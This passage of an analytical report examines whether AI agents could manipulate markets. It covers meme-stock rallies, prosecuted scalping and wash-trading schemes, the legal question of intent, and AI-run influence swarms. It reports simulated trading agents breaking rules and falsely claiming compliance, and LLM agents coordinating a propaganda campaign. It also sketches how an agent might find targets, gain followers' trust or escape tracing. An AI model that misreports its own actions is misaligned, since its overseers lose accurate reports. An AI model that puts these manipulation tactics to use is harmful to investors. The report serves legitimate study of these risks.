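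This is closer to an experiment than January 2021 was, because the post came first and there was little other news to explain such a rise. It suggests that people trusted the account enough to buy before they knew who was using it. A thief with the password might have had much the same effect, just as the attackers who took over Andy Ayrey's account were able to move a memecoin. But the image worked because of what had happened in 2021. An existing crowd took it as a sign that their leader was back, and the same picture from an unknown account would have meant nothing to them.

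GameStop itself benefited from the attention, raising about $933 million later that month by selling 45 million new shares. A listed company can issue new shares to meet demand, much as a memecoin's creator can keep part of the supply, whereas an outside promoter can sell only what they already own.

Retail investors rushed into other companies' shares in July 2025, including those of the online house-buying company Opendoor, the department store chain Kohl's and the doughnut maker Krispy Kreme. All three had low share prices and many short sellers. Opendoor also had a well-known promoter, the hedge fund manager Eric Jackson, and its rise lasted for months. Kohl's shares briefly doubled on 22 July but lost more than half of that gain before the close. Such rallies can therefore happen without Gill, though they still seem more likely in stocks that many people are betting against.

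Short sellers had sold 14.13% of GameStop's publicly traded shares by 15 May 2026, according to MarketBeat's *GameStop (GME) Short Interest Ratio & Short Volume* (2026), compared with about 140% in January 2021. Sherwood News describes short sellers as a critical driver of the stock's rises in both 2021 and 2024. Another post from Keith Gill might still attract buyers, but far fewer short sellers would be forced to buy shares too.

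GameStop's stock closed at $20.90 on 2 June 2026, equivalent to about $84 before the company split each share into four in 2022. Anyone who bought at the peak and held had lost 83% of their money, while anyone who had held since December 2020 had almost five times what they started with.

### RAND's "memetic engineering" scenario

*Emerging Threats to the U.S. Financial System* (February 2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, says the events of 2021 made its researchers wonder whether someone could use similar methods as a weapon. The report considers four threats to US markets: attacks on trading algorithms, deepfakes, the mass selling of bonds, and "memetic engineering". RAND defines memetic engineering as the design of viral ideas "to achieve a specific psychological or material outcome", as quoted in The Sociable.

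In this scenario, a hostile group uses memes to change what investors believe and how they trade. RAND thought a sudden crash was relatively unlikely. It was more concerned about repeated campaigns, aided by AI, that wear down trust in markets over several years. A slow campaign might also avoid triggering trading halts.

RAND judged the risk of serious economic damage to be limited, because such attacks would be very expensive for an adversary and markets already have safeguards. It added that the risk would grow as technology improved and international tensions rose. AI models are far more capable now than in early 2024, which has made persuasive posts cheaper to produce, but the cost of building an audience that acts on them may not have fallen nearly as much.

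The judgement also concerns a hostile state, not an AI agent seeking money. A hostile state would have to damage the whole financial system, but could afford to lose money doing it. An agent would need to move only one stock, perhaps a small one, and then make a profit. The safeguards that protect the whole system would do little to prevent a 20% rise in the share price of a little-known company. They might still stop the agent from selling, since brokers know who their customers are and regulators can trace trades.

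### What an AI agent could copy

A listed stock is much easier for a promoter to sell in large amounts than a memecoin. Traders exchanged more than $13 billion worth of GameStop shares on 25 January 2021, valued at that day's closing price. Someone who had put $50,000, the size of Marc Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal, into the stock at $17 could have sold at $77 for about $226,000 without visibly affecting the price. A sale of that size might use up all the cash in a typical memecoin pool.

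The difficulty is knowing which stock to buy. A good argument can do little by itself. Gill had been making his case since 2019, yet GameStop was trading at $3 to $5 in mid-2020. The price took off only after Cohen's appointment, and the short sellers, Musk and the press all added to the rise. Gill could not have arranged most of that. Many Americans had also started trading during the pandemic, and more than 100 stocks had unusually large moves in price or volume in early 2021, as the journalist Michelle Price reports. Koss, a headphone maker, rose 480% in one day.

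Nobody seems to have counted all the stocks that people promoted on WallStreetBets without success. The nearest substitute is a test of 22 stocks by Semenova and colleagues, in which the forum's mood had no convincing predictive power for 17. Those 17 include Tesla, Palantir and the carmaker NIO, which, like GameStop, were among the forum's favourites at the end of 2020. The test also makes the forum look more successful than it was, because it covered only the forum's most popular stocks and left out ignored posts about obscure companies.

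An AI agent would have a better chance than a person of finding the next GameStop early, because it could write research on hundreds of companies, look for those with large short positions, and keep posting for years. Most of this would be legal if the research were honest. Simply posting in large volumes is less likely to work. PiiQ Media, a security company cited by Catheline, suggested that many bots had promoted GameStop on social media in 2021, but this doesn't show that anyone bought the stock because of them.

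An agent would find it harder to gain trust. Gill published his positions month after month, so his followers could see that he had invested his own money and had not sold. An agent with a brokerage account could do the same, but a person would normally have to open the account and pass the identity checks. If the agent secretly sold while telling others to hold, that person could face fraud charges, as several human promoters have.

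An agent could also leave the promotion to others and bet against herds once they form, which requires no audience. Barber and colleagues found that short selling rose markedly around herding episodes, so some traders were probably already doing this. Researchers have also trained AI traders to exploit trend-followers in simulated markets. On average the price falls within a month, but the losses can be ruinous when it keeps rising. A trader who shorted GameStop at $77 on 25 January 2021 was losing more than $400 a share three days later.

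## Prosecuted promoters: Atlas Trading, the FBI's NexFundAI token and stock ramps

Keith Gill told his followers that he was holding GameStop, and his published positions suggest that he was. In December 2022 US authorities accused eight other social media traders of telling followers to hold stocks that they themselves were selling. Investigators can demand brokerage records and private messages, so their cases reveal much more about a promotion than prices and posts do. But fraud law depends heavily on a person's intent, so it is hard to apply if the promoter is an AI agent.

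### Selling while telling followers to hold

Perry Matlock and Edward Constantinescu founded Atlas Trading in 2018 as a free stock-trading forum on the chat platform Discord. It offered to educate beginners and had more than 150,000 members by early 2021. Anyone could read its main channel for small stocks, but only people approved by a small group could post there. In a civil complaint, the SEC (2022) alleges that seven traders used Atlas Trading, a similar forum called Sapphire, Twitter and a podcast to promote stocks they were about to sell. It accuses an eighth man, the podcast's co-host Daniel Knight, of helping them.

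The SEC calls the practice scalping. One or more of the traders picked a stock, bought it and told others in the group, who could buy while it was still cheap. They gave their followers price targets or said they were buying and holding, and then sold as the followers bought.

On the afternoon of 4 August 2021, Gary Deel, Matlock and Thomas Cooperman owned almost 2.2 million Camber Energy shares, which had cost them about $1 million. The complaint matches their posts with their trades minute by minute. A "swing" in these posts means a position the trader plans to hold for at least a day.

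| Time | What they posted | What they sold next |
|---|---|---|
| 3:37 to 3:38 p.m. | Deel has bought for a swing, and Matlock is buying too | 465,100 shares in four minutes |
| 3:43 p.m. | Deel feels good about holding this week, and Cooperman is buying | 458,303 shares in two minutes |
| 3:51 p.m. | Cooperman, who has no shares left, hints at a big rise | About 238,000 shares in three minutes |
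| 4:06 p.m. | Deel is holding and will buy more after hours | 5,390 shares in five minutes |

The price rose from about 47 cents to 50. The three men did it again the next day and made $54,989 in total, a small sum given that their Twitter accounts had about 613,000 followers between them by the end of 2022.

Stefan Hrvatin's trades in the same stock that September show how little a single post could earn. Three times, he bought 100,000 shares, posted about them and sold them all within about seven minutes. The price rose by 0.6% to 4%, earning him $1,000 to $6,000 each time. His trades in Camber over about a month earned him $249,761.

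Constantinescu waited longer and made about $4.3 million, 17 times as much. He bought 2 million shares at about 50 cents on 1 September and kept posting higher price targets as the stock climbed above $3. On 5 October he repeated his target of more than $10, and about half an hour later he sold everything at an average of $2.61. His posts are unlikely to have caused all of the sixfold rise, so part of his profit probably came from a successful bet on the stock rather than from his influence over his followers.

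Some promotions failed, including the group's first attempt to push up the share price of the drug developer Alzamend Neuro in June 2021. They tried again two weeks later. Some of the men invented losses to keep their followers' trust. John Rybarczyk posted that he was stuck with shares in ABVC Biopharma after making about $68,690 on them. Deel told followers he had lost $20,000 on a stock that had earned him more than $7,000 that day. An AI agent could easily write such messages, but if it traded from a publicly known crypto wallet, its followers could check them against its trades.

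The SEC puts the group's total profit at about $100 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Men Indicted for $114 Million Securities Fraud Scheme*, the criminal indictment puts it at $114 million for January 2020 to April 2022. The eight men had almost 2 million Twitter followers by December 2022, so the larger figure is about $57 per follower, though many people must have followed several of them.

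They had been doing this for almost three years when the authorities brought charges. According to the SEC, its examinations division in Boston referred the case to investigators. The group had deleted some old posts and chats, but account records showed who had sold and when, and private messages showed them planning. Before one promotion, Deel wrote to Rybarczyk, "hugh says get size", passing on advice from another member, Mitchell Hennessey, to buy a lot.

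Someone had also secretly recorded the group's voice calls. In one, Knight said they were robbing idiots of their money. In another, he said he posted less than the others because he expected them to end up in jail or at least in court.

### A dismissal and a reversal

Knight pleaded guilty in March 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*. The other seven asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Andrew Hanen dismissed it on 20 March 2024, before any trial, and refused to pause his decision while the government appealed, according to Law360's *USA v. Constantinescu, et al*.

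Hanen reasoned that the indictment described the wrong kind of harm. Federal fraud law protects money and property, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that it does not protect a person's right to information useful in deciding how to spend their money. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Hanen thought the followers' losses were incidental to the scheme. In his view, the men had deprived their followers only of accurate information about what the men planned to do with their own shares.

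In 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Kousisis v. United States*, a case about a contractor who had lied to win work from a state transport department. It held that using an important lie to get someone's money is fraud, even if the victim receives something of equal value in return. The ruling mattered for the Atlas case because followers who bought a stock at its market price received shares worth what they paid at the time.

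A federal appeals court applied this ruling and revived the indictment on 2 October 2025. Judge Engelhardt (2025), in *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu*, wrote that the men had allegedly used false posts to get followers to part with their money. The men argued that they had meant to make a profit and not to harm anyone, but he called this "a distinction without a difference".

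Quinn Emanuel points out that the decision still leaves courts with little guidance on how to identify a scheme's object. The defendants in *Ciminelli* wanted money too, yet the Supreme Court treated information as the object of their scheme. The uncertainty matters less for an ordinary pump-and-dump, in which the promoter is plainly after the buyers' money.

After the appeal, Hanen withdrew from the case and Judge Alfred Bennett took over. There was still no trial date in April 2026, according to *Case Status*, a page on Matlock's own website. Matlock maintains his innocence there and says he was not in the chat room when Knight spoke of robbing people. The page still invites readers to join Atlas. No court seems to have ordered him or the other six to give up any of the alleged profits.

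Matlock's main defence is that the indictment contains no false statement about any company. He argues that posts such as "holding" or "adding" describe the speaker's own trades, and that price targets are opinions. He says the government conceded in the appeal hearing that it isn't a felony to tell the world a stock is "worth a ton" and then sell it.

The argument is reasonable for price targets but weak for posts in which a promoter claimed to be holding a stock. Deel's claim that he was holding Camber was a factual statement, and he contradicted it by selling over the next five minutes. A follower deciding whether to buy the stock would surely want to know that the person recommending it was selling. The defendants also accepted, for the appeal, that the indictment adequately alleged deception.

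Other courts have not treated such claims as harmless. In 2026 a jury convicted Andrew Left, whose firm Citron Research had mocked GameStop's buyers, of a scheme to manipulate stocks through public statements. The U.S. Department of Justice says he told a television audience that he had closed only a "small size" of a bet against a company when he had closed most of it that day. The jury acquitted him on four counts. In a separate civil case, a New York judge refused a new trial to a penny-stock trader liable for a $2.5 million scalping scheme (Konnath, 2026, *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial*).

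These cases suggest that an AI agent's owner could reduce the legal risk through disclosure. An agent that praises a stock but says that it owns some and may sell at any time has probably not deceived anyone.

### A token made by the FBI

Crypto companies that want their tokens to look popular can pay other firms to fake trades. In 2024 the FBI created its own token, NexFundAI, and posed as a client to investigate firms that sell this service. Prosecutors charged three firms, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, with faking trades in NexFundAI or planning to. In the same crackdown, prosecutors charged Gotbit, a larger firm, over its work for real clients.

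Gotbit supplied wash trades while calling itself a market maker, which normally means a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can always trade. CryptoSlate's *Crypto market maker Gotbit and founder sentenced for fraud, manipulation* reports that Gotbit supplied these trades from 2018 to 2024 for tokens including Saitama and Robo Inu.

Portuguese police arrested Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, in October 2024, and Portugal extradited him to the United States in February 2025. He and the firm pleaded guilty that March. The conspiracy charge alone carried up to five years in prison, but prosecutors agreed to recommend no more than two, according to The Daily Hodl (2025). The judge sentenced him to eight months. She also put the firm on probation for five years and ordered it to stop operating, the U.S. Department of Justice reports.

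Gotbit gave up $22,893,675 in USDT and USDC, two stablecoins (tokens designed to stay worth one dollar). The U.S. Department of Justice says the government took the coins from "un-hosted" wallets, meaning Gotbit held the keys itself instead of leaving them with an exchange. It's unclear how much more Gotbit had earned and spent over the previous six years.

An AI agent that controlled its own keys might still lose its savings. The companies behind USDT and USDC can freeze their coins in anyone's wallet. No company can freeze SOL or ETH, but their prices rise and fall.

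The NexFundAI sting worked because the firms sold their services to strangers. An AI agent that faked its own trades would have no clients, though it could be caught in a similar sting if it hired someone to fake them. Investigators could still study its trades on the blockchain, but linking them to a person could be difficult, especially if the money never passed through an exchange that checks identities.

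### Ramps in small Nasdaq companies

In 2025, US authorities began warning about "ramp-and-dump" schemes in thinly traded stocks, including those of small Asian companies listed on Nasdaq. In a typical scheme, people posing as investment advisers advertise on social media, move those who respond into private chat groups and tell them what to buy. The organisers already own a large part of the available shares and sell as the victims buy. In September 2025 the SEC suspended trading in QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong company listed on Nasdaq, because unknown people had been recommending its shares on social media.

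Recovering the money can take much longer than stopping the trading. On 30 June 2026 federal prosecutors in New York filed two claims for more than $19.5 million in cash and stock from pump-and-dumps based in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims* (2026). There seems to be no reliable total for victims' losses from these ramps, so it's impossible to say what share the organisers kept.

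The prosecutors used civil forfeiture, a claim against property instead of a person. It doesn't require an arrest, which helps when the organisers are abroad. It could also be useful against an AI agent that held money with no identifiable owner. But the government must still connect the money to a crime, which could be hard if no human intended to deceive anyone.

A scheme's own records can help investigators. In an older penny-stock case, an appeals court upheld orders for five people to repay almost $43 million in total. Bloomberg Law's *Money Awards to SEC Over Pump-and-Dump Scheme Upheld on Appeal* (2026) reports that the scheme's internal records supported each person's share of the responsibility. An AI agent's stored messages and transaction logs could be just as useful if someone preserved them and the authorities could obtain them.

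The promoters in these cases all got caught, so they are probably not typical. Prosecutors have good reason to choose schemes that made a lot of money and left plenty of evidence. The Atlas traders used brokerage accounts that investigators could trace to them and discussed their plans on recorded calls. Careful promoters may have kept their money without being identified, while many careless ones may have earned too little to interest a prosecutor. The $100 million that the Atlas group allegedly made is therefore a poor guide to what an average promoter, or an average AI agent, could expect to make.

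### When nobody asked the agent to cheat

Most fraud and manipulation cases in the United States require proof of scienter, meaning intent or knowledge. In the Atlas appeal, Engelhardt described intent to defraud as intent to deceive and to cause some harm by doing so. Taking a person's money through a lie is enough harm. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court would ask what the people around it knew and intended.

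An owner who tells an agent to promote a token falsely and sell it has used a tool to commit fraud, whether or not the agent understood what it was doing. The same would apply to a developer who built an agent for that purpose.

Intent is harder to prove if the owner asked the agent only for profit. In simulated markets, some trading agents have adopted manipulation that nobody requested. An owner who had no reason to expect this would have a strong defence against a criminal charge the first time it happened. The defence would be much weaker if the owner noticed false posts, left the agent running and kept the money. In civil securities cases, US courts generally accept recklessness as scienter, the state of mind required for fraud. In criminal cases, they can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. No court seems to have applied these rules to the owner of an AI agent that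 started a pump-and-dump on its own.

The SEC accuses the Atlas traders of breaking section 17(a) of the Securities Act, among other laws. The Supreme Court ruled in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that parts of that section do not require intent to deceive, so carelessness can be enough. An owner who gave an agent a brokerage account and an audience without supervision might therefore face a civil case even without meaning to deceive anyone. But the section covers only securities, which most memecoins are not.

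Investigators could not rely on an agent's written reasoning to reveal the missing intent, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *ReguSim*. They gave language models $100,000 of imaginary money to trade under various market rules, such as limits on daily price moves. In one earlier run, a DeepSeek model wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, well beyond a 10% limit. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order followed all the rules.

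Newer models also broke the rules. The simulator rejected 8.9% of orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 11.5% from Anthropic's Claude Fable, though some rejections involved information the models had not been given. Rejections were more frequent when the models were told to maximise profit. The rules covered price limits and short selling, not deception, so the test isn't evidence that the models would run a pump-and-dump. But the results show that an agent's explanation of its own conduct can be wrong, so an owner who relied on one without checking the trades could miss a violation. A court might then have to decide whether the owner had been careless or reckless.

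### Which laws still cover memecoins

SEC staff said in a February 2025 statement that typical memecoins are not securities. Under US law, one kind of security is an investment contract, in which people put money into a shared enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. The staff reasoned that memecoin buyers do not pool their money in a business, and that they hope other people's enthusiasm will raise the price.

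Kulis's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Rug Pulls* explains that, as a result, most memecoin creators do not have to register their tokens with the SEC, and buyers lose the protection of securities law. The statement had no legal force and did not cover tokens that were memecoins in name only. The SEC's 2026 interpretation kept the same basic position. A token tied to an AI agent could still be sold as part of an investment contract if its promoters promised that the agent's trading would make money for holders.

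Wire fraud law doesn't depend on any of these definitions. It covers schemes to get money or property by lying over electronic communications, and prosecutors used it against Gotbit. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, another US regulator, can also pursue fraud and manipulation in tokens that count as commodities, and states have their own fraud laws. But federal wire fraud requires intent, and the SEC's power to act against carelessness doesn't apply in the market where an AI agent could most easily operate without a broker.

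Wire fraud law may even cover schemes that trick other programs. Prosecutors accused two brothers of taking $25 million by exploiting automated crypto-trading bots. A judge refused to dismiss the charges, ruling that a new method could still be wire fraud, according to Cointelegraph's *Bros who tricked MEV bots with their own medicine must face trial*. The ruling did not decide whether the brothers were guilty. The same reasoning might apply to schemes such as bob-p2p, which targeted AI agents, because the money belongs to someone even if a program decides to spend it.

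The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing rules for crypto. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) has banned market manipulation in many tokens since the end of 2024. One form of manipulation it bans, almost exactly the Atlas method, is buying a token, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on the price without disclosing that interest.

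Under MiCA, a promoter who spreads false information about a token can also break the rules without knowing it was false, if they ought to have known. An owner who left an agent unsupervised might find such a case harder to defend against than an American charge of intentional fraud. But these rules cover only tokens that trade on a platform covered by the regulation, or whose backers have applied for them to trade on one, so a new memecoin in an automated pool may fall outside them.

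A temporary arrangement that let existing crypto companies serve EU customers without a MiCA licence ended on 1 July 2026. Unlicensed off-ramps should therefore be harder to find in Europe, although an agent could still look elsewhere.

### Tom Lin's proposals

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, thinks that laws written for people with visible bad intentions will be hard to apply to AI. He argues that even the developers of a trading system may not know why it made a decision, so there may be no intent to prove. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises his other concerns, which are that AI can move prices before anyone has time to react, that legislators take years to agree on new rules, and that regulators have less money and older technology than the firms they oversee.

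He mainly proposes using enforcement instead of waiting for new laws. The SEC and the Justice Department would seek heavier penalties from brokers, asset managers and similar firms for misconduct involving AI, and would go easier on firms that had tried to prevent it. He suggests a scoring system like the one US courts use when sentencing companies. Serious aggravating factors would raise a firm's score, and a good compliance programme would lower it.

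Critics of regulation by enforcement say that firms can't follow rules they learn about only when someone else is punished, and that similar violations may bring very different penalties. Lin replies that regulators should publish clear guidance alongside the penalties. That would help with consistency, but it wouldn't speed up the courts. The Atlas traders' case has already produced two opposite rulings on whether the indictment described a crime, and it involves human defendants, account records and recorded calls. A first case about an AI agent that manipulated a market without being asked to would probably take at least as long.

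Lin's approach also relies on firms that regulators can punish. A broker could refuse to connect an AI agent to an account unless a person agreed to supervise it, or could block trades that followed the agent's own posts. Either would be a useful safeguard for listed stocks, but an agent that trades memecoins from its own wallet doesn't need a broker. A similar policy for memecoins would have to work through the companies that host the agent, run the launchpad or exchange its tokens for ordinary money.

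He also suggests encouraging small investors to buy diversified funds and hold them for the long term, which would limit their losses from the manipulation of any single stock. This is good advice, but people who buy a token because they find its name funny are probably the least likely to take it. His other suggestion is that regulators test how financial institutions would respond to false information created by AI. Such tests could reveal weaknesses in large banks and funds, but they would do little for the few hundred people who might buy an obscure token in its first hour.

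## AI-run accounts and AI-made content that move an audience

Truth Terminal owed much of its early audience to Marc Andreessen's endorsement. An AI agent with a token to promote might instead try to make its own crowd by running hundreds of accounts that post, comment and repost one another's content. Software can clearly do the posting, but it is less certain whether people respond, and most of the evidence concerns responses that would not move a price.

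A campaign's reach is the number of people who see it. Belief is whether they accept what it tells them, and purchase is whether they spend money as a result. Most studies report reach because platforms count views and followers automatically, but reach is a poor guide to purchases. In the BVB pump, for example, most members watched without buying. Belief isn't always necessary for a purchase, since many buyers of GOAT probably cared less about Truth Terminal's religion than about whether other people would buy.

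### Ten operators on a simulated network

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents ran a political campaign on a simulated social network modelled on X. The University of Southern California (USC) publicised the experiment in March 2026. The network had 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3. Ten were operators, instructed to promote a candidate and spread a campaign hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents had views that fitted the campaign, and half opposed it.

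Each simulation lasted 50 rounds. In every round an agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from other accounts picked at random. It could then post, comment, repost, follow someone or stay silent.

The researchers varied what the operators knew. In the simplest version, they knew only the goal. In another, they also had a list of their teammates' names. In the most elaborate version, they had the names and met in a private channel every five rounds to review how their posts had done and suggest tactics, which a separate agent then turned into a shared plan. The researchers ran each version three times and measured coordination by how much the operators interacted with one another, how similar their posts were, and how often they reposted the same things.

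| Measure | Goal only | Teammates' names | Names and meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reposts that came from other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Possible links between operators that formed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of operators' posts (1 is identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators reposted (1 is identical) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
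| Reposts by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

On several measures, the list of names alone had about as much effect as the list and the meetings together. One operator said it reposted a message because several teammates had already engaged with it and another repost might bring it a wider audience.

The benefit outside the group was smaller. Ordinary users reposted the operators about 36% more when the operators knew one another, and 59% more when the operators also held meetings. Ordinary users did not comment more often, and the operators' audience did not become more varied. The share of original posts containing the hashtag rose from 42% in the goal-only runs to 47% and then 54%, but the goal-only runs differed so much from one another that these increases could be chance.

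It is also doubtful that the names alone caused the change. The paper's main text describes agents with no explicit guidelines on coordination, but its appendix describes the prompt with the teammates' names as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The goal-only operators also seem to have recognised one another, probably by the secret hashtag in their posts. Each had nine fellow operators among 49 other accounts, so random reposting would have picked them about 18% of the time. The actual figure was 82%.

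Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that such automated campaigns were already technically possible. That seems right for the coordination, since a 2024 model managed it and current models are far more capable.

The audience's response may not carry over to people, because the same language model played both the audience and the campaign. More than 80% of the sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer of the operators' posts, which shows how readily Llama imitates a partisan who joins in. A random draw helped to decide when each agent acted. One account in five was an operator, a far higher share than a campaign could hope for on X. The simulated users had no money and couldn't get bored and close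 the app. Orlando and colleagues point out that using a hashtag doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it. The experiment therefore measures simulated reach, and it can't show how many people would believe a campaign or buy anything.

A larger simulation has the same problem. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) ran campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded changes in "configured belief variables", which are numbers the designer built into the simulated population. These changes are useful for testing software that detects campaigns, but they can't be used to measure how well a campaign persuades people.

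### What a swarm could do, and how much help it needs

Daniel Thilo Schroeder was also the first of 22 authors of a widely discussed warning in the journal *Science*. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, work towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight. They describe five advances that make one possible:

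- Thousands of personas can coordinate without a person directing each one.
- Agents can map a social network and find the communities most likely to listen.
- They can vary their language and timing enough to fool detectors built for copied posts.
- They can test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work.
- They can stay in a community around the clock for months or years, slowly changing how its members talk.

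Someone promoting a token could use all five. Finding receptive communities might be the most valuable, since people who have bought one joke token are more likely than most to buy another. But the paper is about democracy, and it presents the harms as conditional. Its clearest evidence on persuasion predates language models. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of that human-run operation. Their forecast is reasonable, but the example shows that a large operation can fail to change minds.

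Newer evidence shows agents doing more of the work. In September 2026, The New York Times described crude campaigns in which agents handled every stage, from opening fake accounts to coordinating their posts. According to a reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US officials and security researchers traced the campaigns to the Iranian and Chinese states and to two Israeli companies. The agents used freely available Chinese models, which people can run on their own hardware, where no AI company can shut them down.

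One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, denies trying to influence anyone. Its co-founder said it had bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, and he said they had little success. He had a reason to play down the results, but it is believable that nine in ten accounts failed.

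The Iranian campaign did better, with nearly 80,000 followers. Meta seems to have removed the same network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) gives a similar follower count, 79,400, and describes the same anti-Republican memes from accounts posing as ordinary Americans. Meta called the engagement "meaningful but limited", and none of the politicians and news outlets that the operators approached agreed to work with them. But Axios describes only 35 accounts, which a few people could run by hand, and the operators used AI to make only some of the content. If the two reports describe one network, it is unclear how much of its following the agents earned without human help.

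Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found generative AI in every influence network it described, but Meta had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Walulya, October 2026) also found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Both findings are compatible with the officials' account. A few crude campaigns have apparently run with little supervision, but no one has documented a large one that also worked well.

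### Many posts, few readers

Better content doesn't seem to be enough to attract an audience. A Russian network that Meta removed had invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and staffed it with fictitious people who had AI-made photographs, videos, biographies and research articles. After about $6,400 of advertising, its Facebook pages had some 200 followers and its Instagram accounts another 200, which works out to at least $16 per follower.

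Another network, run from France and Spain, also used AI in some form. It spent $21,400 and had about 184,200 followers on Facebook, or roughly 12 cents per follower. Its operators first ran patriotic advertisements with no political message to attract real people in France and several African countries, then added political content later. Some of the followers may have been fake, but polished content can't explain such a wide gap between the two networks, since the one with more elaborate personas did far worse.

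Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar operations by people misusing the company's model, Claude. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and used more than 250 X accounts to comment on the stories. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles drew little visible engagement. A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts for political clients in Malaysia. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The Turkish company's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes, but Anthropic could not verify these figures.

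Fake views also make reach hard to measure. They may still be worth buying if they cause a platform's software to show a post to real people, which is how bump bots get a memecoin onto Pump.fun's front page.

### Patriot Bait: 17,000 subscribers and a failed token sale

A Russian speaker known as bandcampro ran a Telegram channel for five years, posing as a patriotic American veteran. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* calls the campaign Patriot Bait and concludes that his motive was money, not political influence. The security company found his working files exposed online, so it could see his instructions to the AI as well as his posts.

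In September 2025 he began using AI to make images for the channel, and later to write its text. His scripts gave Google's Gemini a news story, and Gemini rewrote it in the cryptic style of QAnon, a conspiracy movement popular with his audience. He approved the posts before they went out, unless he switched on automatic publishing. After one long working session he apparently slept for nine hours, and woke to find that the bot had posted every 20 minutes all night and had used Russian slang in its English posts. He had Gemini write a posting schedule that matched American hours.

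Gemini also set up his servers and fixed his code, so one man did work that would once have needed a small team. Gemini's help probably does not account for most of his 17,000 subscribers, because he opened the channel in February 2021, more than four years before he started using AI. But Trend Micro gives no subscriber count from before he started using it.

He planned to make money from a pump-and-dump and asked Gemini how much one round would earn once his chatbot had 5,000 active users. The chatbot rewarded users for recruiting others, but it was not working when Trend Micro examined it. He also announced the sale of a token called HYPE. Blockchain records show that the sale was cut short before it raised any meaningful money.

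His only known success was stealing from subscribers. He offered them a fake wallet program that gave him control of their computers, and he took over and emptied at least one victim's crypto wallet. The amount he took isn't public, so his total earnings are unknown. Even a completed token sale might have disappointed him, since the BVB pump drew only about $8,000 of trading, though its members had joined specifically to trade.

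### War news, then a token

The investigator ZachXBT exposed a more profitable network in March 2026. According to BeInCrypto's *If Meme Coin Scammers Can Do This*, its operators bought X accounts that already had followers, gave them AI-generated personas and posted false or exaggerated news about war and politics several times a day. The accounts reposted one another, and larger accounts replied to or quoted them without realising what they were. The stories reached millions of views.

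On 22 February 2026 ten of the accounts promoted a token called ORAMAMA, which they never mentioned again. ZachXBT estimated a six-figure dollar profit, though BeInCrypto does not explain how he calculated it. Soon after he published his findings, 11 accounts blocked him at the same time, so one person or group probably controlled them all.

Unlike bandcampro's campaign, this one apparently both gained an audience and made a sale. AI supplied the personas and made it easier to post constantly. But the operators had bought the original followers, and nothing suggests that an AI agent chose the token or decided when to sell. The six-figure profit also does not look large for millions of views. By comparison, the thieves who took over Andy Ayrey's account made hundreds of thousands of dollars from that account alone, though its followers were already interested in memecoins.

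### The Pentagon image

False news can also move a market directly. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on social media, and US share prices dipped, then recovered within minutes. The Regulatory Review's figure of $500 billion lost within minutes is probably too high, because that would have been more than 1% of the value of all US shares, and the main indexes fell by much less.

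Some of the sellers may have been programs. The Regulatory Review cites an estimate that accounts using AI carry out more than 60% of US stock trades, and a program can sell in response to a headline without anyone believing it. The fall is therefore only indirect evidence that people were fooled.

To profit, the image's creator would have needed to bet beforehand that prices would fall and close the bet almost immediately, because a false report about a famous building is easy to check. Enthusiasm for a joke token can last longer because there is no factual claim for an official to deny.

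### Reach, belief and purchase compared

| Case | Reach | Belief | Purchases or sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues' experiment | Reposts and hashtag use by simulated users | Not measured | Not measured |
| Russian accounts on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users saw 70% of the content | No detectable effect on opinions | Not measured |
| Iran-linked network, 2026 | About 79,400 followers | Not measured | Not measured |
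| French agency's fake news sites | Little visible engagement | Not measured | Not measured |
| Patriot Bait | About 17,000 subscribers | Not measured | No meaningful money from the token |
| ZachXBT's network | Millions of views | Not measured | Estimated six-figure profit |
| Pentagon image | Not measured | Not measured | Brief fall in share prices |

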